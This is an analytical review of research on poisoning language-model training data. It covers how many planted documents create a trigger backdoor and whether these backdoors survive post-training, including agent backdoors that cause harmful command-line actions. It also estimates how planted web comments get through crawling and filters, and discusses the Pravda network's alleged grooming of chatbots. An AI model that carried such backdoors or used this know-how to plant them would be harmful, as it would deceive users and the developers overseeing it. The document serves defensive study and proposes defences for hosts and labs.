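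The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison rate for 250 documents was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

For the 600-million-parameter model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens, the same 420,000 tokens were 0.0035% of the data. The attack was about equally strong in the two models, even though the share differed by a factor of more than 20. It also began to work at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, particularly with 500 planted documents.

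"Near-constant" is a reasonable description of these results, but the experiment measured the threshold only coarsely. Souly and colleagues tested no number of documents between 100 and 250, so the minimum could have risen from 120 for the smallest model to 240 for the largest without showing up in the results. Even then, it would have only doubled while the corpus grew more than twentyfold.

Souly and colleagues also tested the finding in other settings. In one, they took a partly trained version of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Models needed somewhat more examples when many of them were in the same training batch. They suspect that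 a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and that many poisoned examples in one batch contribute to only a single update.

They also fine-tuned finished chatbots to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. For one of them, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the equation

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the total number of training examples and $\beta$ the number of poisoned ones. By this equation, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000, and about 34 out of 100,000. The share falls from 3% to 0.03%, while the number hardly changes. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same data, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

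### Why more clean text may not dilute a backdoor

Souly and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the extra clean text they train on. The trigger's rarity probably matters too. If almost no clean document contains it, adding a billion clean documents gives the model almost no evidence against the planted behaviour.

Clean text can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that poisoned fine-tuning examples can fail to produce a backdoor on their own but succeed when mixed with similar clean examples. The clean examples show the model that the changed behavior depends on the trigger.

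The same reasoning suggests that facts and opinions should be harder to plant when the corpus already covers the subject. A planted claim that one aircraft maker is better than another competes with everything else the model reads about the two companies, and a larger corpus usually contains more of it. Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors with triggers, and Zhang and colleagues tested belief manipulation only at 0.1%, so neither result shows whether 250 documents could shift a model's general opinion of a company.

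Another experiment by Bordt and Pawelczyk, which involved no attack, gives some idea of how much text it takes to teach a model a fact. They wrote thousands of paraphrases of each of four texts about invented subjects, such as a Martian government, and added as many to the training data as the model needed to make steady progress. By the end they had added 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million per text, and the model answered 25% of the questions about the texts correctly. Each text took roughly 15 times as many tokens as 250 of the gibberish documents contain, even though nothing else in the corpus contradicted the invented facts. The comparison is loose because they spread the learning over the whole training run and weren't looking for the smallest amount that would work.

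Overall damage to a model is different again, and here researchers do measure the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that were identical except for the poison and compared their perplexity on clean text. They found that the relative increase, $\Delta$, approximately followed

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate and $C$ and $a$ are numbers fitted to the data. They prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with the poison rate, $a$ should normally be 2, so halving the poison rate would cut the damage to a quarter. In their experiments it wasn't a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. They propose that rare but informative examples in the data account for the difference. Whatever the exact exponent, damage of this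 kind shrinks as the share shrinks, so a few hundred documents among trillions of tokens should do almost nothing to a model's general quality. That is bad news for anyone hoping to notice a backdoor through a drop in performance.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

A planted behaviour affects users only if it is still there when the lab releases the model. Souly and colleagues found that the German-switching backdoor worked almost every time just after the poisoning, then faded over at least 1,700 more training steps on clean data. In one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, fast at first and then slower and slower. The speed also depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data, but they compared only three cases and drew no general rule.

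At first sight, studies conflict on whether post-training removes the effects of poisoning. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish, context extraction and belief manipulation persisted after it. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training on their poisoned Pythia model by teaching it to answer in English even when the user wrote in German, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. Similar training on a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced the rate to below 30% but didn't eliminate the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their main result, the gibberish from 250 documents, would survive realistic post-training.

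In most of this evidence, post-training seems to remove a planted behaviour when it happens to train the model against that behaviour. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which is the opposite of the jailbreaking attack, and the simulated safety training trained the model against replying in German. Ordinary post-training wouldn't teach a model to stop producing gibberish after a string of characters that never appears in the post-training data. Earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues fits this pattern less well, since their backdoors survived safety training, particularly in larger models. But they inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model on a large amount of malicious data, which an outsider who can only publish on the web couldn't do.

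### Poisoned pretraining data and AI agents

A poisoned agent can do more harm than a chatbot that produces gibberish, because it can act on a user's computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) that poisoned pretraining data can make an agent take a harmful action. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used three stages of clean post-training to turn each into an agent that works through a computer's command line.

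At a poison rate of 0.1%, the strongest version of the attack succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. Post-training barely changed the figure for the largest model, which was 92.0% after the first stage. On standard tests of general ability, the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% after pretraining and the clean model averaged 58.3%, so these tests would not have revealed the poisoning.

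Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 tries produced the harmful action. They argue that this is fair because a deployed agent meets many users and the attacker needs to succeed only once. But it makes the attack look more alarming than a single-try rate would. If each try is independent, a 92.7% success rate over 32 tries could reflect an average success rate as low as 8% per try. The other versions of the attack were much weaker, at 10.5% or less for the largest model at the same poison rate.

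They tested lower rates with one of these weaker versions, using a single run at each rate. The attack succeeded on 20% of prompts at a poison rate of 0.1%, on 0.8% at a rate of 0.01%, and on 1.4% at a rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The researchers attributed the slight rise at the lowest rate to chance. Still, clean models never produced the action, so even 1.4% is evidence that the backdoor survived.

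All the models in this study trained on the same number of tokens, so it doesn't test the constant-number finding. It does suggest that larger models are more vulnerable to the same amount of poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar trend for context extraction but not for their other attacks.

### The doses in tokens

Doses of planted text are easier to compare in tokens, because a poison rate depends on the size of the corpus and documents vary in length.

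| Study | Corpus (billion tokens) | Poisoned tokens | Behaviour | When tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 | 100 million | Four attacks | After post-training | Three persisted |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 | 1 million | Gibberish | After post-training | Persisted |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 | 100,000 | Gibberish | After post-training | No clear effect |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | 210 | 210 million | Context extraction | Before post-training | Worked |
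| Bordt and Pawelczyk | 210 | 21 million | Gibberish | Before post-training | Worked |
| Souly and colleagues | 6–260 | 420,000 | Gibberish | Before post-training | Worked at every size |
| Souly and colleagues | 6–260 | 168,000 | Gibberish | Before post-training | Failed |
| Hu and colleagues | 100 | 100 million | Harmful action by an agent | After post-training | Up to 92.7% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | 100 | 500,000 | Harmful action by an agent | After post-training | 1.4% of prompts |

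The two studies that looked for a minimum dose of gibberish agree quite well. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect at 1 million tokens but not at 100,000, and Souly and colleagues found an effect at 420,000 but not at 168,000. Their documents and tests differed, so the agreement is partly luck, but it makes a threshold for this behaviour of a few hundred thousand tokens more believable.

The agent study suggests that the threshold is higher for more complicated behaviour. Its smallest dose was slightly larger than the one that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' study, but it rarely worked. Post-training may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the gibberish in the earlier study survived post-training at only twice this dose, in a corpus of the same size. Anthropic likewise limits the constant-number finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger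 low-stakes behaviors".

### The distance to a frontier model on the real web

The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were each trained on 10 trillion or more tokens, at least 38 times the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used. The required number of documents stayed nearly constant while the corpus grew more than 20-fold, which is a good reason to expect that it won't grow in proportion to still larger corpora, but these experiments didn't test that at frontier scale. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026), which combines published results on compromised AI agents, likewise doesn't assume that a success rate from one experiment applies to another.

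Labs also train frontier models differently, and many add a stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model sees mostly high-quality text. Hu and colleagues say that nobody knows how this stage affects a backdoor. Clean training weakened the backdoor in Pythia, so the added stage might well weaken one too. But Hu and colleagues' results suggest that frontier models' greater size could make them more vulnerable.

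The researchers also put their poisoned documents straight into the training data. Text planted on the web has to be collected by a crawler and pass any filters, so the number of pages an attacker needs depends on how likely each page is to be included. If one planted page in a hundred reached the training data, getting 250 documents in would take 25,000 pages. Gibberish may be especially hard to get in, because a filter that removes improbable text could catch it. Zhang and colleagues expect fluent text that favours one product to pass more easily, but nobody has shown that a constant number of documents is enough for that kind of poisoning.

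A lab could test much of this on its own models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their large training runs at several poison rates, then check which ones remain at the end. Such tests need not make the model much worse. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments, including the two poisoning attacks, in a single training run and changed 1.8% of the training data. Their model answered 55.2% of a set of unrelated test questions correctly, compared with 55.5% for the same model trained without the experiments.

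## Comments on ordinary websites, followed through crawling and filtering

The experiments on poison doses did not cover how text gets from a web page into training data. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues published the first study to follow planted text through a modern data pipeline. They chose comments on ordinary websites because comment sections let people add text to pages they don't control.

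The researchers compare the method to a propaganda campaign that floods social media with posts, except that crawlers take the place of human readers. They assume the attacker has no access to a lab's data and doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit.

In their own copies of pages that Common Crawl had collected in December 2025, the researchers replaced existing comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words. They posted nothing on real websites, since that could have harmed the sites and their users. They also ran test sites on their own machines to confirm that a posted comment appears in the page a crawler downloads.

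### HALFLIFE: an estimate of the inclusion probability

The researchers call their method HALFLIFE. It estimates the inclusion probability as a product of three probabilities, each of which assumes that the text has passed the previous stage:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered}).$$

A page is "injectable" if an outsider can add text to it. The text is "captured" if it survives extraction. It is "not filtered" if the page then passes the Dolma 3 filters.

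Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. Of the comments they planted, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments survived filtering. The inclusion probability is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the three factors multiply to 0.13%.) The table shows what happens to 100,000 crawled pages at these rates.

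| Step | Share that passes | Pages left of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The planted comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

Most of these losses have little to do with the planted text, because the filters evaluate whole pages and one short comment seldom changes the result. The English filter, for example, removes about 60% of the pages that reach it. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, a difference the researchers didn't consider significant. Having a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, didn't significantly improve the survival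 rate.

The first factor is the least certain. Graf and colleagues counted pages with comments, but many sites let only registered users post. In an appendix, they report that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment software, or 23%, accepted comments without an account. If the same share applied to the 3.4%, the inclusion probability would fall to 0.03%.

But the appendix seems to count comment software more broadly. Its pages came from 100 of the crawl's files. The whole crawl has 2.16 billion pages in 100,000 files, according to *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Vaughan and Nagel, 2025). If those 100 files were of average size, about 17% of their pages had comment software and 3.9% accepted comments without an account, close to the 3.4% in the main estimate.

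HALFLIFE also has no factor for moderation. A spam filter may reject a comment, or the owner of the gardening site may delete it before a crawler arrives. The researchers acknowledge that protections they couldn't see in a page's code may make their estimate too high.

### What 0.13% means for an attacker

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3's documents. The first figure is a share of crawled pages, while the second is a share of the documents left after filtering. Filtering discards most pages, so the surviving comments would make up more than 0.13% of what remains. Both figures are upper limits that nobody is likely to reach, because they assume that an attacker alters every Wikipedia article or comments on every page that allows it. Still, the comparison shows that protecting Wikipedia alone would leave a larger part of the corpus exposed.

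Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get that many into a corpus. This range allows for a lower inclusion probability than they measured, and it includes pages without comments, where the attempt fails. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could reach that many pages.

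The threshold used for this range comes from a quite different attack, in which much longer documents made a model produce gibberish. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 comments contain only about 3% as much text as that attack used, and nobody has shown that they would be enough to poison a model.

Changing a model's opinions could be much harder. If it requires planted comments to make up a certain share of the training data, such as 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token corpus, two million of them would have to survive filtering. If each page the attacker tries has a 0.13% chance of getting a comment into the corpus, the attacker would have to try about 1.5 billion pages, or roughly 70% of the December crawl.

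### Why advertisements did not work

Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's websites, so Graf and colleagues checked whether automatically placed ads could carry poison. They examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 pages from the same crawl and found no text ads. Almost 93% of the slots were empty. An ad network usually chooses the ad by auction when a visitor's browser loads the page and runs its scripts, but Common Crawl saves the page without running them.

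Some crawlers do run the scripts, so the researchers downloaded 10,000 of the pages again with a crawler that runs them. Most slots now filled, but 76% of the ads loaded in separate frames, whose contents browsers keep apart from the rest of the page. Another 5.6% put text directly into the page, but this text consisted of topic suggestions from Google and stray code, and none of it came from advertisers.

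The study left out sponsored articles and ads that a site owner places directly. The owner controls what appears in those cases, and the researchers thought an attacker would struggle to buy enough of them.

### What machine rewriting removes

Developers can also use a language model to rewrite messy web pages as cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives this step. They took pages that had passed the filters, planted in them the four kinds of poison from the 2024 study by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

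| Kind of poison | What had to survive | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | The repeated text | 1.0% |
| Jailbreaking after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Favouring one company over another | The claim | 65.3% |

The rewriting model cleaned up strings that looked like errors but kept statements that read like normal prose. The harmful content of the jailbreaking examples survived in 70% of documents, but without the trigger a model can't learn from it when to misbehave. Rewriting therefore looks like a good defence against backdoors that depend on odd strings but a poor one against planted opinions, because an accurate paraphrase keeps the opinion.

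### Planted opinions before and after post-training

Because opinions survived rewriting best, Graf and colleagues used them to test the effect on models. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, using about 40 tokens per parameter. The planted texts favoured one company in each of three pairs of rivals. The researchers then took statements favouring that company, made a second version of each with the two names swapped, and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. Models trained without the planted texts assigned the original version a higher probability slightly more than half the time.

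The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that figure at the lowest and highest poison rates.

| Parameters | Before post-training, 0.001% | Before post-training, 0.1% | After post-training, 0.001% | After post-training, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
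| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before post-training, the higher rate shifted every model by about 20 points. At the lower rate, the shift grew with model size. The larger models also trained on more text, so the same poison rate gave the largest model 20 times as many planted tokens as the smallest. The total amount of poison may therefore explain the growth better than model size does.

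Post-training then removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest kept less than 15%. In the largest model, a hundredfold increase in poison barely changed the remaining shift, so part of it may be noise.

The format of the planted text mattered too. The texts behind the results in the table were laid out like a conversation with a chatbot, so a filter could easily spot them. Plain text without that layout shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before post-training, but no shift remained afterwards.

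Planted opinions persisted in the study by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, which used different post-training data and an extra post-training stage. We don't know which difference matters, so the fading that Graf and colleagues found may be specific to their post-training.

The training test also bypassed the pipeline. For each experiment, the researchers mixed 40 short texts directly into the training data, repeating them to reach the chosen poison rate, so no model in the study learned from comments that had passed through extraction and filtering.

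### Why opinions faded with size while a backdoor grew

In the agent study by Hu and colleagues, a planted backdoor worked more often in larger models, even after post-training. Opinions showed the opposite trend, and no experiment has explained why.

The trigger may be the main reason, since post-training data almost never contains it and so does little to weaken the backdoor. An opinion about two companies lacks this protection, because learning to give balanced answers could weaken it even if the training examples never mention either company. If larger models learn more from each example, they could be better at both remembering a rare trigger and picking up the balanced style. Hu and colleagues also suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

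They also suggest that post-training easily overwrites a pattern of responding but may leave a belief intact. This doesn't explain the contrast, because the opinions that faded look more like beliefs than patterns of responding.

The two studies also measured success differently. Hu and colleagues counted one harmful action in 32 tries as a success, which can pick up a weak tendency, while Graf and colleagues looked for a shift in the model's average preference. The model sizes also barely overlap, since the agent study covered models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Planting an opinion and a backdoor in the same models, with the same post-training, would show whether the difference is real.

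### How much the result depends on the pipeline

Graf and colleagues used Common Crawl as a stand-in for the labs' own crawlers and tested a single set of filters. Other developers collect and filter data differently. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mix of pages from third-party providers and a selected part of Common Crawl, with separate filters for different kinds of content.

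The choice of filters can greatly change the inclusion probability. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the same sample of raw Common Crawl pages through their reconstructions of three public pipelines. The FineWeb reconstruction kept 8.7% of the pages, the DCLM reconstruction kept 0.2%, and the reconstruction for C4, an older corpus, kept 15.3%. If pages with comments pass the filters at the same rates as other pages, and the first two factors stay the same, the inclusion probability would range from about 0.005% to 0.37%.

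Even the result of text extraction depends on the tool. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, applied the same filters to the output of three extraction programs. Of the pages that survived with at least one program, only 39% survived with more than one. Graf and colleagues used Resiliparse, a relatively permissive program. In *WCXB* (2026), a comparison of extraction tools, Resiliparse kept 22.8% of the passages it should have removed, compared with 6.6% for Trafilatura. A stricter tool might also keep fewer comments, but *WCXB* didn't test that.

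None of the pipelines distinguishes much between poisoned and clean text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* compared three published sets of poisoned examples with their clean originals, and the survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

The same study checked a simulated pipeline against a real dataset. Two of the crawls used to build FineWeb contained 36 pages of generated nonsense from a site built to trap crawlers. The researchers' version of FineWeb's filters let through 3.0% of such pages. At that rate, about one of the 36 would reach the released dataset, and the researchers found exactly one there. One page is weak evidence, but it suggests that simulations like HALFLIFE can be roughly right about filtering.

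We can't infer the inclusion probability at a commercial lab from these results. A lab could measure it by running HALFLIFE on its own crawler and private filters, without posting anything online.

### Defences for hosts and labs

Hosts can make pages harder to inject by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and using moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues found that 85% of the pages with comment software used the same publishing system, so safer default settings in that system could protect many sites. Because the three probabilities multiply, halving the share of injectable pages would halve the inclusion probability for every lab that uses the crawl.

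The researchers propose that labs and dataset maintainers use comment-aware extraction, which treats comments separately from the rest of the page so that they can be removed or filtered more strictly. Removing comments takes little work, since Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* and Trafilatura already have a setting that controls whether to include comment sections.

Removing all comments may make a model worse, because people write useful things in them. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, trained classifiers to sort web pages into 24 formats and estimated which mixture would best prepare a model for particular tests. For MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the best mixture included extra question-and-answer forums. Comments under articles may be less valuable than forum answers, so a lab would have to measure how removing them affects the model. The classifiers can help find pages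 that consist mainly of comments, but they label whole pages and can't separate a comment from the article above it.

Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. This is easier than isolating the comments, but it also gives the article less weight.

Finally, a lab could compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added user text as riskier. Most new comments on a busy site would be honest, so the comparison could only help a lab choose which text to inspect. This method also requires an earlier copy of the page, but 783 million of the 2.16 billion addresses in the December 2025 crawl were new to Common Crawl.

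Where earlier copies of a page are available, existing pipelines already group them with the latest one, so a lab could check what had changed before discarding the older copies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report that describes Dolma 3, explains that the dataset's deduplication step groups near-identical documents and keeps the one with the latest crawl date. At present, if someone adds a comment to an old page and nobody removes it, this step may replace a clean copy with the poisoned one.

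### Smaller languages

Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could more easily saturate the web text of a smaller language. Their pipeline keeps only English pages, so they didn't measure the inclusion probability in any other language.

*SomaliWeb v1* (2026) combined two web collections with the Somali Wikipedia, for a total of 1.37 million documents, or about 588 million tokens, before cleaning. Only 9,021 of the documents were Wikipedia articles. Poisoning a given share of that collection would take about 1/17,000 as much text as poisoning the same share of a 10-trillion-token corpus.

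A small corpus gives an attacker little advantage in planting a backdoor if that takes roughly the same number of documents at any corpus size. It probably helps more with planted facts and opinions, since fewer other documents compete with them.

Stricter filtering also does more harm when text is scarce. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a Hindi model, reports that web crawls often contain little text in languages like Hindi and a lot of noise. The model's developers therefore scored pages for educational value and toxicity, but a fluent false statement could do well on both. Removing every comment would further reduce the little text available, so developers working in these languages have more reason to check comments individually.

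## State propaganda sites and the dispute over LLM grooming

A state can publish on its own websites instead of planting comments on other people's. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. It is suspected of LLM grooming, which means publishing in bulk so that language models will repeat a narrative. Since early 2025, researchers have argued about whether the network's operators are trying to do this and whether they succeed.

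Intent, exposure and effect each need separate evidence. Propaganda written for chatbots may never reach one, and a chatbot may process a page without repeating its claims as true.

### The Pravda network

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the Pravda network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat, according to EUvsDisinfo, an EU project on Russian disinformation. The network is separate from the old Soviet newspaper Pravda. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that it has 150 sites. About 40 of them are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine.

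The sites only republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials, which they translate into dozens of languages. Hardly anyone reads them. The network's English-language site about NATO had about 1,000 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers each.

Counts of its output differ. The figure of 3.6 million articles a year equals about 10,000 a day. Pulse-Z reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, counted about 6,000 a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025.

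Some of this material has reached Wikipedia. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. The Russian and Ukrainian editions had 1,502 of them.

### The case that the network targets chatbots

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a Washington non-profit that studies disinformation, published *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, which examined 108 new domains and subdomains of the network, most of them automated and nearly identical. The paper concluded that the network "appears" to exist to flood language models with pro-Kremlin content. The argument rests largely on the network's huge output and tiny readership, since someone who wanted human readers would presumably do more to attract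 them.

This inference is reasonable, but copying and translating articles automatically costs very little, so the operators may not have needed a clear purpose. A contractor paid by volume would have behaved the same way.

In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials there that more varied information would have more influence on the training of future AI, according to The Decoder. His speech gives the theory some support because it shows that the idea was circulating among propagandists and officials in Moscow, but it is only indirect evidence about whoever runs the Pravda network.

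In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that the network was already succeeding (*A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025). NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, on 15 false stories that the network had spread since April 2022. The chatbots repeated the false stories in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and did neither in 18.2%.

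These percentages fit a total of 450 answers, or three from each chatbot about each story. Axios' *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda* describes a 2024 audit of other Russian propaganda in which NewsGuard also used three prompts per story: one that asked about it neutrally, one that assumed it was true, and one from a supposed "malign actor" who wanted the chatbot to produce disinformation. If the 2025 audit had the same design, only a third of its prompts resembled honest questions, and the overall figure doesn't show how often the chatbots answered those wrongly.

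NewsGuard didn't release its full set of prompts or the rules it used to classify the answers, so outsiders can't check the 33.5% figure. It also had a commercial interest in the result, because at the same time it launched a service to protect language models from foreign influence. The figure may still be right, but it doesn't show that the chatbots got the stories from the Pravda network, which copies its material from other sites.

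### The reply: data voids

In October 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues proposed data voids as a different explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* A data void is a topic with few reliable pages, so unreliable ones dominate search results. If only a Pravda site has written about some secret laboratory in Armenia, a chatbot that searches for the laboratory will find that site, whether the network has published a hundred other articles or a million.

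On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions in English to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, five closely matched obscure claims on Pravda sites, and three concerned broad falsehoods that major media had debunked. The researchers asked every question in Manchester and in Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city, and collected 416 answers.

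Twenty-one answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 were responses to the ten narrower questions. The researchers argued that successful grooming would have produced citations on all kinds of topics, so they concluded that data voids explained the results better.

Only four of the 34 answers used the Pravda link to support the claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with known disinformation, but about a third counted the Pravda site among "conflicting reports". Only one identified the site itself as a source of disinformation.

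The averages combine chatbots with very different results. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, which must have cited the network in roughly 40% of its 80 answers to the narrower questions. But Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, so counting links is a poor way to measure how much propaganda a chatbot passes on.

Data voids filled by the network also can't fully explain those falsehoods, because 17 of the 21 answers that supported them didn't rely on a Pravda link. The chatbots may have found the same claims elsewhere or agreed with the question. The researchers think it's unlikely that the models made the claims up, since several chatbots supported the same ones and none invented a web address.

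A data void doesn't rule out grooming, either. An invented event has no reliable coverage at first, so whoever invents it creates the void and fills it at the same time. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, while someone trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics. This is a good argument that the network isn't carefully targeting voids, but a weaker one against grooming through bulk publishing, which would fill some voids by accident.

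The study is therefore decent evidence that the network had little influence on answers about well-covered subjects in spring 2025, although it tested only three claims about such subjects. It provides much less evidence about the network's purpose.

### Telling training from retrieval

A link in an answer normally shows that the chatbot's search found the page, not that the model trained on it. A false claim without a link is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned it in training, read it on a page it didn't cite, or taken it from the wording of the question. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a Global Disinformation Index study, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways and that only one produced citations, so it sometimes read pages without citing them.

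Accounts of the NewsGuard audit often confused retrieval with training. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", but the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* cites the same audit and describes the network's articles as part of the training data. In response to a later study by ISD, an OpenAI representative told reporters that part of the problem came from internet search results rather than manipulation of the model, according to the Odessa Journal.

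Timing can sometimes show whether an AI tool learned a false claim in training or found it while answering. On 20 October 2026, a fake video linked to Russia falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. By 2 November, the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* had reported that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated the video's claims. Thirteen days is far too short to crawl a claim, pretrain a model on it and release that model, so the tools must have found the claim while answering.

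DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about training. The audit found the network's articles in Common Crawl and reported further signs that language models had ingested them. It isn't surprising that Common Crawl contains the articles, since it copies so much of the web. The articles would still have to pass a lab's filters. Deduplication should remove many of them because the sites are so similar, but it would probably miss translations.

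Even without filtering, the network's output would be a small part of a large corpus. If an average article has 500 tokens, a year's output at the 2024 rate comes to

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 500 = 1.8 \text{ billion tokens},$$

or 0.018% of 10 trillion. The experiments on planted opinions give no clear answer about such a rate, because they disagree on how much of the effect survives post-training.

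A single false story would make up far less of the corpus. If all 150 sites carried it once, it would amount to 75,000 tokens, about 1% of what Bordt and Pawelczyk used for each of their invented subjects. The comparison is rough, since their model was small and a frontier model probably learns more from each example. Still, it suggests that one of the network's stories could reach a model's answer far more easily through retrieval than through training.

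### Sources cited during elections and about the war

Alyukov and colleagues, like NewsGuard, based their questions on known falsehoods, which most users never ask about. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined answers about an election instead. The study comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga that NATO accredits but doesn't command. The researchers collected 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election.

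Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that a hostile state owns or influences, compared with 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations. Most were to openly Russian sources, such as state media and government institutions.

This result fits neither side of the earlier dispute very well. The covert network hardly mattered, which weakens the theory that it has groomed chatbots. But the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so a shortage of reliable pages can't be the main explanation. The researchers attribute most of the difference to how the assistants select sources in Russian. Answers about the 2026 Swedish election support this explanation, since 20.9% of those in Russian also cited hostile sources. The researchers think Latvia's figure is higher because Russia has long tried to influence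 Russian-language media there.

The hostile citations did not become more frequent before the election, which the researchers take as a sign that coordinated interference wasn't the main cause. On its own, this is fairly weak evidence, because a network that publishes thousands of articles every day doesn't need a special effort before a vote. The network's 1% share is more convincing evidence.

The answers were generally factual but rarely identified state-owned sources as such. In *Invisible Source Skew*, DiResta (2026) makes the related argument that AI companies' unseen decisions, as well as foreign propaganda, are reshaping what people read.

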